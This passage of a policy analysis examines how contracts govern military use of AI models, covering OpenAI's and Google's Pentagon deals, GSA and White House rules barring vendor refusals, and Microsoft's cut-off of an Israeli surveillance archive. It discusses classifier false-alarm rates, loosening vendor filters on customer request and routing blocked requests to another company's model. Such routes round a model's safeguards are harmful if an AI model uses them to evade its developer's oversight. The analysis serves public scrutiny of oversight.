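| "tracking" | Tracking needs a target and has to persist. A single question that names nobody is a search. |
| "monitoring" | This also implies persistence, so a search that runs once is not monitoring. |
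| "the Department understands" | The parties could have written "this limitation prohibits". They chose something weaker, and the choice must mean something. |

The contract's wording weakens the argument about "surveillance". FISA defines "electronic surveillance", but the contract says only "surveillance". The March text also mentions the "use" of commercial data, and that word would have no effect if analysing purchased records could never count as surveillance. Courts usually avoid readings that leave words without effect. Still, the hostile lawyer would have precedent inside the government, which, as Laperruque explains, has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already holds.

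The persistence argument works better for some queries than for others. Carson's examples include asking who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near a certain street on one day, and it's hard to call that tracking. But if the agency asks once where a thousand people went over a year, the data already covers the year, so the agency gets what following them for that year would have produced.

This agency can't easily rely on the word "intentionally," since it set out to learn about the residents of an American city. The word matters more when an agency buys a worldwide dataset for foreign intelligence and expects to find Americans in it. If 1% of the prayer app's users were Americans, Special Operations Command acquired data on the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without intending to. A lawyer consulted by Jeremy Howard added, in an opinion thezvi also reprinted, that the word leaves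 careless and even reckless surveillance outside the prohibition.

The phrase "the Department understands" seems to be the weakest loophole, because a party that records its understanding of a promise will have trouble arguing later that it meant something narrower.

The phrase "U.S. persons and nationals" leaves a gap even when read plainly. According to the former CIA lawyer, it omits undocumented immigrants and foreigners who are in the country legally but temporarily. Any list of a city's residents would include both groups. The agency could say that it was looking only for them, but it would probably have to search everyone's records to find them.

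Carson himself thought the March text would be an improvement if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, because it restricts commercial data more than current law does. This made the Pentagon's agreement odd. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, wondered why officials would accept it just after they "tried to nuke Anthropic" for requesting something similar. Drawing partly on private sources, thezvi reports that in the last talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon insisted on analysing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans.

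Perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more, or cared less about the clause than about who was asking for it. The Pentagon may also read the clause much as Carson's hostile lawyer does. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, raised the possibility that OpenAI and the Pentagon understand their contract differently. The published terms don't name anyone to settle such a disagreement. According to CNBC, as cited by The Intercept, Altman told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract.

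### Does the contract freeze today's law?

Much of this wording depends on laws and policies that can change. OpenAI says the contract refers to them "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. Mulligan wrote that the company "intended it to mean" the law at the time of signing.

The best evidence for OpenAI's position that the contract fixes the rules as of a certain day is that it cites the version of Directive 3000.09 issued on January 25, 2023. Tillipman, in Washington Technology, thinks this citation gives OpenAI limited support. She thinks the answer depends on wording nobody outside has seen, such as a phrase adopting the rules "as in effect on" a certain day. Elsewhere, the published clauses refer to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without a date.

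Howard and Versweyveld conclude that OpenAI is wrong. Drafters can use a "freezing clause" to keep later changes in the law from affecting a contract, but these clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, and the published text has none. They read the dated sentence as describing what the directive requires, not as a promise. They also cite two Supreme Court cases. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple who had held free railway passes since 1871 lost them because Congress later banned free passes. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to obey "all applicable" rules, and Howard and Versweyveld take the decision to mean that this included future rules.

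*Mottley* is a poor fit because Congress had made it illegal for the railway to keep its promise. The fear about OpenAI's contract is that the law will become more permissive, and the Pentagon could then still lawfully keep a stricter promise. Such a promise would limit only what one department does with one product, so it wouldn't bind Congress, contrary to what Howard and Versweyveld suggest. *Winstar* helps OpenAI a little, because the government was liable for breaking its promises to the banks even though Congress was free to change the banking rules. A government promise can therefore outlast a change in the law, at least as a claim for money, but the contract's published wording doesn't seem to contain such a promise.

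A freeze would also protect less than it appears to, because the 2023 directive already permits autonomous weapons that meet its conditions and the Pentagon already treats buying Americans' data as legal. If Congress banned those purchases, "all lawful purposes" would cover fewer uses with or without a freeze.

### Cloud, safety stack and false alarms

OpenAI's main practical safeguard is its safety stack, which consists of trained refusals, classifiers and other technical controls around a model. Claude Gov also had a safety stack and company engineers to help deploy it, so thezvi objects to OpenAI presenting these as a contrast with Anthropic. But Anthropic couldn't change Claude Gov once the Pentagon had it, whereas OpenAI says it supplies its model only through the cloud, runs and updates the safeguards itself, and has "full discretion" over the stack. Fortune (2026) reported that on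 the day of the deal Altman told staff the government was willing to let OpenAI build its own stack. If the system works as OpenAI describes, a blocked request stays blocked until OpenAI changes something, so the default favours the vendor. In the abstract of her Washington Technology article, Tillipman suggests that this control may restrict the Pentagon more than the contract terms Anthropic wanted would have.

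OpenAI also argues that supplying its models only through the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those would need the model on board. This is true of a weapon that must keep working after an enemy jams its radio link. But a model in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, as human pilots already do, so Astral Codex Ten sees no reason the restriction would exclude autonomous weapons in general.

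The classifier is the safeguard that matters for surveillance. Suppose Pentagon staff send a million prompts and ten of them cross a red line. Also suppose the classifier catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of permitted prompts.

True flags: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

False flags: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Share of flags that are violations: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 ≈ 1%

Violations are so rare that about 99 of every 100 flags are false alarms. The vendor in the earlier table, who considered a missed violation nine times as bad as an unnecessary stop, acted when the probability of a violation reached 10%. After a flag alone, that probability is only about 1%, so even that vendor should have someone look at the prompt before stopping the work. An automatic block would make sense only if missing a violation were about a hundred times as bad as stopping a permitted request. That may be true of help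 with a nerve agent, but it's harder to argue for a query about who travelled where.

At fifteen minutes each, the flags would take a reviewer about 250 hours. If a stricter setting cut the false alarm rate to 0.001%, there would be about ten false flags, and roughly half of all flags would mark real violations. However, stricter settings usually miss more violations.

The figure of ten violations also depends on how the contract is interpreted. If the prompts are all one-off searches of purchased data, Carson's hostile lawyer would count none of them as violations, and every flag would be a false alarm. A classifier applies the interpretation its builders trained into it and can't establish that the Pentagon agreed to it. It may also lack facts missing from the prompt, such as whether the agency bought the data or obtained it with a warrant. And if it scores each prompt separately, it could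 pass a thousand single searches that together follow one group of people for months.

### Who reads the flags

OpenAI says that engineers with security clearances will help the government use the system, and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". It hasn't explained what they can see or whether they can stop anything. The amended contract of February 27, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. Because their job is to help government employees use the system, these engineers are badly placed to accuse the units they work with of a violation.

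The same document has a section called "System Oversight", which may set out a review procedure, but the government redacted all of it. The papers that The Intercept received on Google's and xAI's deals contain no such section. A national security lawyer consulted for Astral Codex Ten doubted that the Pentagon would give OpenAI's staff a meaningful role in sensitive work.

Even a reviewer who saw everything could do little alone. Secrecy rules would stop a cleared researcher from describing a classified prompt to the public or to OpenAI managers without clearances. A military reviewer might be reassigned for objecting. One former Pentagon official who had worked on AI asked The Intercept whether a one-star general could raise an alarm "without the Defense Secretary moving them around".

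Altman told staff that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise but did not want its opinion on whether military actions were good ideas. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he said, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. Deciding that a prompt breaks the contract is a different kind of decision, but if OpenAI then blocks the prompt during an operation, the effect on the commander will be nearly the same.

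The former CIA lawyer would use the contract to give the company a chance to review new kinds of use and withdraw its product from bad ones. This would at least identify who decides. But it resembles the phone call that Michael held against Anthropic, so the Pentagon would probably resist it.

### Would a refusal break the contract?

Some blocked requests would be lawful. Tillipman asks which provision would then control, the permission to use the system for all lawful purposes or OpenAI's discretion over its safety stack. She thinks the answer depends on unpublished contract language.

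The Pentagon could argue that it paid for every lawful use and that OpenAI withheld some of them. thezvi reports that both sides in the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic cared so much about the wording because they believed an "all lawful use" clause would prevent the vendor from building a model to refuse lawful and otherwise safe requests. OpenAI could reply that the clause permits lawful uses without guaranteeing that the model will answer every prompt. It could also point to the "safety and oversight protocols" that qualify the permission. Its case is strongest on surveillance of Americans, where it can say that the safety stack enforces a ban the Pentagon accepted in March. Its case is weaker if it blocks an autonomous weapon that Pentagon policy allows.

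During negotiations, the Pentagon sought a version of the contract that called for "OpenAI Mission Models", built for national security with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says it rejected this wording and that the government released an earlier draft by mistake. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon now says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with the company. The February 27 agreement has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text, so outsiders can't check what replaced the phrase.

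According to Lawfare, the GSA's draft AI clause would have prohibited vendors from refusing lawful government uses on policy grounds. With wording like that, the Pentagon would have a much stronger claim that a refusal breached the contract.

Altman seems to place more hope in the product than in the wording. Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that he told employees good models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". OpenAI has less of that bargaining power when the customer has alternatives. In September Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's mistake had been to rely on a single model. He said military users of Maven, Palantir's data and targeting platform, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all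 classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If OpenAI blocks a request, the user may be able to give it to another company's model, in which case OpenAI would have kept its own model out of the work without preventing it.

### Since March

OpenAI's models have spread through the Pentagon without any public dispute over a particular use. Michael's remarks suggest they have reached Maven, and on August 31 ChatGPT joined the department's GenAI.mil portal, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The terms OpenAI published were for classified systems and may not govern that portal. The company's post has no update after March 2.

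In that update, OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon planned a working group of leaders from AI labs, cloud providers and the department's policy and operational staff. The group might have taken up disagreements, though OpenAI described it as a forum for "ongoing dialogue" on AI capabilities, privacy and national security, and mentioned no power to examine logs or interpret a contract. Its members could discuss a disputed flag, but the Pentagon and OpenAI would still have to settle it. No account of a meeting seems to have become public.

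## Google and the "any lawful use" rule: the customer decides

The Department of War (2026) issued its strategy memo on January 9, seven weeks before the break with Anthropic. In it, Hegseth gave his acquisition chief 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" wording into all of the department's contracts for AI services. He added that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

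Permission for any lawful use and a model free from constraints are different demands. The first concerns what the contract lets the customer do with the model, while the second also requires the model to do the work when asked. OpenAI's agreement meets the first demand, but meets the second only if OpenAI's filters never block a lawful request. Google's April 2026 agreement seems to come closer to meeting both.

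The 180 days ran out on July 8. It is unclear whether the acquisition office has rewritten every contract, but OpenAI, xAI and Google had all accepted the wording by the end of April.

### What Google reportedly agreed to

Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published their agreement on classified work, so the public knows its text only from press reports. The news site The Information described it in late April, citing one person familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Reuters repeated the quotations but could not verify them. A source confirmed the phrase "all lawful use" to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026), and Google said the deal amended an existing contract.

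By this account, one sentence of the contract names two purposes that the system is not intended for and "should not" serve. They are mass surveillance within the country and autonomous weapons, which here include choosing targets. The sentence ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control". Anthropic's red lines covered the same subjects, but this wording is much weaker. Drafters who want a binding ban normally write "shall not", and a Pentagon lawyer could treat "should not" as a statement of good intentions. As in Anthropic's drafts, the reported terms also name nobody outside the Pentagon to judge what counts as "appropriate".

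It's also unclear how much of the sentence the closing words about human oversight qualify. If they apply only to autonomous weapons, the Pentagon should never use the system for domestic mass surveillance. If they apply to both, the Pentagon may use the system for mass surveillance of Americans as long as a suitable person supervises.

The Jerusalem Post quotes another clause, which denies Google any right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". The clause covers only "lawful" decisions, so it doesn't stop Google from objecting to illegal uses. But Google would first have to find out about such a use on a classified network, and then persuade a court that the Pentagon's lawyers had misread the law.

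Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. This default favours the customer, unlike OpenAI's arrangement, which favours the vendor by leaving OpenAI in control of its own safety stack. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

Suppose the agency with the purchased location data asks Google's Gemini its question and a filter blocks it. The agency's lawyers have already concluded the analysis is legal, so the agency asks Google to loosen the filter. If anyone raises the surveillance clause, the agency can point to the officer who supervises the analysts. The agency doesn't need an outsider to agree with its reading at either step.

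Google can still choose which projects to join. Tom's Hardware reported that the company left a $100 million drone swarm programme. Its employees had less influence over the classified deal, which nearly 600 of them opposed in an open letter. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that such protests had much less influence than in 2018, when Google gave up its work on Project Maven, then a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage.

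### The rule in civilian buying

The General Services Administration (GSA) tried to apply the same rule to civilian purchases. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause GSA released in March, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would have barred the system from refusing a task because of the vendor's "discretionary policies" and overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

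As its one concession, the draft would not have required a vendor to retrain a model or alter its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. The vendor would presumably have had to switch off a filter that enforced its usage policy, but could have left a trained refusal in place. This would have given a company determined to keep a red line a reason to enforce it through training, which the customer would find harder to inspect or adjust than a filter.

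The draft also gave the customer nearly all the evidence. The government would have owned the prompts, answers and logs. Vendors would have had to follow "eyes off" procedures, under which their staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the government could see a record of each time they did. The system would also have had to give the government a summary of the steps between each question and its answer, which anyone investigating a violation would want.

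GSA released the draft through the comment process for an update to its catalogue contracts, which left companies very little time to respond (Sheppard Mullin, *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts*, 2026). Industry objected strongly, and GSA published a revision on June 17. The revision dropped "any lawful Government purpose" and limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work set out in the contract or order (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence. By August, the big technology companies appeared to be complaining mainly about other issues, such as the treatment of open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

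A licence limited to a scope of work can restrain a customer even without explicit red lines. Under the March draft, an agency that had bought a chatbot to answer questions about benefits could also have used it to trace people's movements, if that was legal. Under the June wording, the vendor could object that tracing people was not part of the order. But an agency that expects this objection can avoid it by describing the work as "data analysis".

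GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19. The agency planned to add it to its catalogue contracts on November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA still has to take the clause through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, and had given no dates for this by early October. Will does not list the licence among the changes GSA made after June, which suggests that GSA kept the narrower version. If so, a vendor's ban on some use is less likely to conflict with the clause, and more bans may remain in force than the clause's precedence over vendor terms would suggest.

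The final clause also defines "government usage context", which the March draft left undefined. The term covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. The March draft let vendors treat technical data, such as token counts, as their own only if it contained no such context. If the final clause limits vendors in the same way, a vendor might have no right to use a record showing that an agency's queries about one city had suddenly tripled. An outsider would probably first notice surveillance through a record like that.

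### The White House's version

In May, officials were circulating draft policy on who decides how the government uses the technology it buys, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House weighs reining in contractors’ control over how agencies use AI* (2026). A source said the aim was to make clear that the elected government, "not solely a company", determines "what is a lawful and appropriate use". Anthropic had accepted that some mass surveillance might be legal but argued that its model still should not do it. As described, the draft would have the government decide whether such a use is appropriate, as well as whether it is lawful.

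A White House official dismissed talk of a coming order as speculation. The sentence does not appear in the memorandum President Trump signed on June 5, but the memorandum has much the same goal. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), known as NSPM-11, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade, or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

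Taken literally, the rule is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's "full discretion" over a safety stack in its own cloud, since a filter that blocks a request prevents a use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the rule more mildly, as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". On that reading, OpenAI could keep its filters if the Pentagon approved them first.

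NSPM-11 also directs agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with this policy. The order covers subcontracts, so a vendor can't avoid it by selling through a company like Palantir. Agency heads can grant waivers for up to a year. In the earlier formula, the order raises C, the vendor's cost of stopping a lawful use, for every national security supplier.

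The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes restraints and guardrails in the memorandum alongside the push for faster adoption. But the civil liberties group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for obeying the law. Still, EPIC's complaint is hard to dismiss, because the memorandum also states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government.

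### Who inside the Pentagon would judge

A commander normally makes the first judgment, with advice from a military lawyer. Federal law forbids officials to interfere with that advice, but the commander doesn't have to follow it. Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, so their successors may reasonably wonder how much disagreement he will tolerate.

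Autonomous weapons go through an additional review under Directive 3000.09. Before formal development begins, the 2023 version requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering (now Emil Michael) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Approval is required again before the military fields the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing Michael. The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

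The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A language model that drafts a list of targets for an officer to approve doesn't fit that definition, so the panel would have no reason to examine it. The panel also reviews weapons before they enter service, and commanders mostly decide how their units use them after that.

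NSPM-11 gave Hegseth until September 3 to update the directive, and it is unclear whether he has done so. In a client alert on the memorandum, Crowell & Moring (2026) warned that an update could mean "radically changing the American approach to AI-enabled warfare". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a more modest update to terms whose meaning is disputed.

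Hegseth's January memo puts pressure on all these reviewers. It created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements not set by statute. The senior review under Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the board could apparently waive it. Hegseth also wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has since set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

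The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate a use afterwards, has access to records that a vendor would never see, and reports to both Congress and the Secretary. The Secretary can block an inquiry into sensitive operations or intelligence, but the inspector general must then inform Congress. The position also became less secure in January 2025, when Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

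Several reviewers are much less likely than one to miss a violation if they think independently. Suppose a unit's lawyer, a senior official and an inspector general would each miss a particular violation 40% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. If all three rely on the same opinion from the Pentagon's general counsel, the chance is 40% again. Officials tend to defer to a single opinion on questions of lawfulness.

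### The case for leaving it to the customer

The strongest reason for letting the customer decide is democratic. Voters can replace a president, and the president can replace a defense secretary, but neither can replace the head of an AI company. NSPM-11 states that public trust in the military rests on "an unbroken chain of command and accountability". People who were glad Anthropic held out against mass surveillance might feel differently about a vendor whose owners opposed defending an ally and wrote that into the usage policy. Anyone who thinks the Pentagon should not buy location data can ask Congress to forbid it, and a statute would bind every agency and cover every vendor's model.

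The government also knows more about each use. A prompt that looks like an attempt to track Americans might come from a team searching for a hostage, and only people with the rest of the file can tell. Showing that file to an outside judge would expose the operation to more people. There may also be no time to ask a judge, since an air defence crew has seconds to act and many missions would end before a week-long dispute was settled.

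A common rule also matters more when there are many vendors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said avoiding dependence on a single supplier was a priority. If a planning tool passes a task through four companies' models, and each company has its own red lines, the task has to satisfy four policies, each as its company interprets it. Officers already have to know the law of war, and under "any lawful use" they don't also have to learn each model's terms.

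Michael told CNBC in May that the Pentagon wanted guardrails "in some ways", as long as they fit "our values, our mandate, our restrictions".

### Objections and replies

The democratic argument is weakest where elected officials haven't decided anything. Congress never voted to let the Pentagon assemble Americans' movements from commercial data. The Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers concluded that existing law allowed purchases of that data. An "any lawful use" clause permits uses like this when Congress hasn't addressed them.

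The law's silence matters more as technology improves. Suppose an analyst needs a day to reconstruct a year of one person's movements. Doing this for a million people would take 4,000 analysts a working year, so nobody needed a law against it. If a model could do the same work in a week, the old law would permit something lawmakers had no reason to consider.

Defenders of the clause can reply that Congress should change the law and that a company is a poor substitute. That's a good answer in the long run, though Axios reported in April that Congress had stalled on military AI. But a contract limit still leaves the decision with elected government. The Pentagon, under civilian leadership, accepted Anthropic's limits for about two years and was free to stop buying. The argument from elections shows that a company shouldn't be able to impose a limit on the government, but it doesn't rule out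 the government agreeing to one.

Secrecy and speed are good reasons to keep outsiders from halting an operation, but they don't rule out a later review by people with security clearances. Federal judges and congressional staff already handle highly classified material. A question about where a city's residents went last year is rarely too urgent to review a month later. A rule for all vendors could just as well include the two red lines.

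The lack of a remedy is harder to answer. Officers who break the law can face discipline, congressional committees can cut a programme's funding, and a vendor can decline to renew its contract. These checks all depend on someone finding out about the violation, and people whose records the Pentagon searched in secret are unlikely to find out. International tribunals have sometimes reviewed whether a government that judges its own compliance did so in good faith, but none of the reported terms gives any tribunal that role.

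Even so, the weak sentence in Google's agreement might be somewhat useful inside the Pentagon. A military lawyer who thinks a project amounts to mass surveillance could tell her commander that the department agreed the system should not be used that way. The commander could still overrule her, and Google would probably never hear about it.

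## Microsoft and Israel: a vendor investigates its customer

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense after hearing about a use that its terms forbade. The unit had reportedly stored a large volume of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Four months earlier, Microsoft had reviewed its work for the same ministry and found nothing wrong.

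Microsoft ran these services in its own data centres under its standard terms, so it could switch them off, which Anthropic couldn't do at the Pentagon. But Microsoft could see little more of what its customer was doing than Anthropic could, because it had promised its customers not to look.

### The first review

In January 2025 the press reported how heavily the Israeli military had relied on Microsoft during the war in Gaza. Employees objected, and the company ordered an internal review and hired an outside firm, which it didn't name, for additional fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. On May 15, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its Azure cloud platform or its AI services to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), who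 covered the announcement for the Associated Press, noted that it was unsigned.

Microsoft was fairly open about the gaps in this review. It can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, and it couldn't see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. But neither gap explains why the reviewers missed the phone calls, which were apparently stored on Azure.

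The question the reviewers asked explains more of it. They were looking mainly for harm, and connecting a recording to an airstrike would mean following it from the server to an analyst, a list of targets and a pilot. Most of that trail lies inside the Israeli military. The reviewers had only Microsoft's documents and employees, so they would probably have found no evidence of harm even if harm had occurred. Their result was therefore weak evidence that there was none.

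### Unit 8200's phone calls

On August 6, The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* made a much more specific allegation. It reported that Unit 8200, Israel's rough equivalent of the NSA, had been storing millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank in a separate area of Azure since 2022. The report drew on internal Microsoft files that the Guardian had obtained, and on interviews by the newspaper and two partner outlets with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence.

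The unit's own servers could store only the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. With Azure, it could record nearly everyone and typically keep the calls for about a month, so officers could listen to conversations from before a person became a suspect. Sources from the unit said that officers had used the recordings to research bombing targets in Gaza and to find excuses for arrests in the West Bank. Several also insisted that the system had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis.

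It isn't clear how much Microsoft knew. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met chief executive Satya Nadella in late 2021 and, according to Microsoft's records, spoke of "sensitive workloads" without mentioning phone calls. Microsoft said Nadella joined for only ten minutes and that nobody discussed what the data contained. Employees below him seem to have known more. The leaked files suggest that engineers expected raw intelligence, including audio, and some staff in Israel appear to have understood the purpose, which one source said was easy to figure out.

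If that is right, part of the evidence was already inside Microsoft during the first review, but dozens of interviews did not uncover it. The reviewers may have talked to the wrong people or asked about the wrong thing, and some employees may have kept quiet.

After the story appeared, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft was helping or had helped it store or process data. That denial is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found in its own records a few weeks later.

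### A finding without the recordings

On August 15 Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from a technical consultancy. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the review followed two principles, that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and that it does not open a customer's files in this kind of investigation. The investigators therefore worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and chat messages, Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

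The leaked files give some idea of what business records can show. By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes of data in Microsoft's Dutch data centres, enough for roughly 200 million hours of audio. If Unit 8200 recorded a million calls an hour, the rate in its internal slogan, and kept each one for 30 days, it would have held about 720 million calls at a time.

Calls in storage: 1,000,000 × 24 × 30 = 720 million

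Room per call: 200 million hours ÷ 720 million ≈ 17 minutes

Most phone calls are shorter than that, so the servers had ample room for the alleged archive. But drone video could also have taken up the space, and some of the data may have belonged to other military units. Storage bills don't show what the data was or whose it was, though an engineer's email about audio files could, as could someone who had worked with the recordings. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's reporting drew on sources outside Microsoft who had "information we could not access", and that this had helped the review.

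Microsoft also applied a different part of its terms. In May it had said the terms forbid uses that inflict harm or affect people in ways the law prohibits. In August it said they forbid storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. Under that rule, storing the calls is a violation whether or not anyone can trace a recording to an airstrike.

The new rule was also easy to interpret, so the difficult part was establishing the facts. Lawyers could argue at length about whether one search of purchased location data counts as surveillance, but an archive of a whole population's phone calls is mass surveillance on almost any reading.

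Microsoft has never explicitly said in public that the ministry broke its terms. Smith wrote only that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In private, the company told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the terms of service, according to sources quoted in *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (Davies and Abraham, 2025).

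### Covington's role and the ministry's reply

Covington collected the facts and Microsoft decided what to do about them. Smith told employees that Microsoft is "a company" and not a government or a country. He compared the decision to any other choice about what to sell and to whom.

A senior executive told the ministry about the decision roughly a week before the public announcement. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company went over the decision with the ministry and gave officials a chance to show that their use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. That put the burden of proof on the customer, apparently after Microsoft had already decided. To meet that burden, the ministry would have had to describe an intelligence archive to a foreign company. Microsoft hasn't said whether officials tried, and it mentions no outside body to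 which they could have appealed.

A law firm is a reasonable choice for part of this job, because its lawyers know how to search years of email and question reluctant employees, and they have a reputation to protect. But Microsoft chose Covington, defined the assignment and kept the full findings. It describes both reviews as "attorney-directed", which usually helps a company keep such work confidential. In the same summary, it says that its formal human rights assessments typically go to outside experts in the field "to ensure a neutral, rights-based review". This investigation was not one of those assessments, and Covington had no power to question Israeli officers.

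Covington started the second review with the name of a unit, the country where the servers were and the kind of data on them. Microsoft had also hired an outside firm for the first review, so independence doesn't explain why the second one succeeded.

The Decoder, a technology news site, complains that nobody ever examined the data. The complaint is fair, since examining the files would have settled what they were. But hospitals, banks and other governments also keep files on Azure, and they would worry about a provider that opened a customer's data whenever a newspaper made an accusation. Smith gave this worry as a business reason for the rule.

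### What the cut-off achieved

Microsoft made its announcement seven weeks after the Guardian's report. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the report, so even if Microsoft had abandoned its privacy rule in September, it may have found no recordings to examine.

Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the archive to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the reporters' questions. Israel Hayom (2025), an Israeli newspaper, reported that analysts expected the change to slow the unit and make it somewhat less efficient, but not to paralyse it. Microsoft had stopped the surveillance from running on its own servers, but its terms could not prevent the unit from continuing it elsewhere.

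The ministry also kept most of its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity support. Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups asked the company to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military and government.

Losing Unit 8200 cost Microsoft little. Its executives had expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. If the total was $500 million, that is $100 million a year, or less than 0.04% of Microsoft's annual revenue of about $280 billion. Israel could take its business elsewhere, but it could not cut Microsoft off from its largest market, as a vendor's home government could. Israel did have some leverage, because Microsoft develops important products there. About 30 of the company's product groups work in the country, according to Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*.

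Most of the pressure on Microsoft came from protesters and investors. Protesters interrupted Nadella's speech at a conference in May and broke into Smith's office in August. In July, 60 investors demanded a review of how the company monitors customers who misuse its AI tools. They held $80 million of shares in a company worth more than $3 trillion, so Microsoft presumably worried more about the publicity than about their votes. Ynet adds that such uses of Microsoft's technology exposed the company to lawsuits and fines in Europe.

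In the earlier formula, C was low for Microsoft and H was rising, so it could act on incomplete evidence. C might have been much higher if the customer had been an American agency. Smith says Microsoft applies its principle on mass surveillance in every country, but we can't tell from the Israeli case whether it would cut off the NSA.

H rose largely because of the press. The archive had been running since 2022, and Microsoft disabled the services only after people leaked the archive's existence to reporters. A customer with more discreet staff, or one that draws no protests, could break the same rule for years.

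### Project Nimbus

Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the Israeli government under Project Nimbus, a contract they won in a 2021 tender that Microsoft lost. Israel had reason to want different terms from Microsoft's. Justice Ministry lawyers warned in a 2022 opinion, described by +972 Magazine, that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Under Nimbus the companies agreed to build data centres on Israeli soil, which keeps the government's data further from foreign regulators.

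In October 2025 the three outlets behind the Unit 8200 story reported that the Nimbus contract also bars Google and Amazon from restricting how the Israeli government uses their services, even when a use breaks the companies' terms. Under the reported terms, a company that cut off an agency would breach the contract and could face penalties. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports only that the contract is believed to make it hard for either company to cancel on its own.

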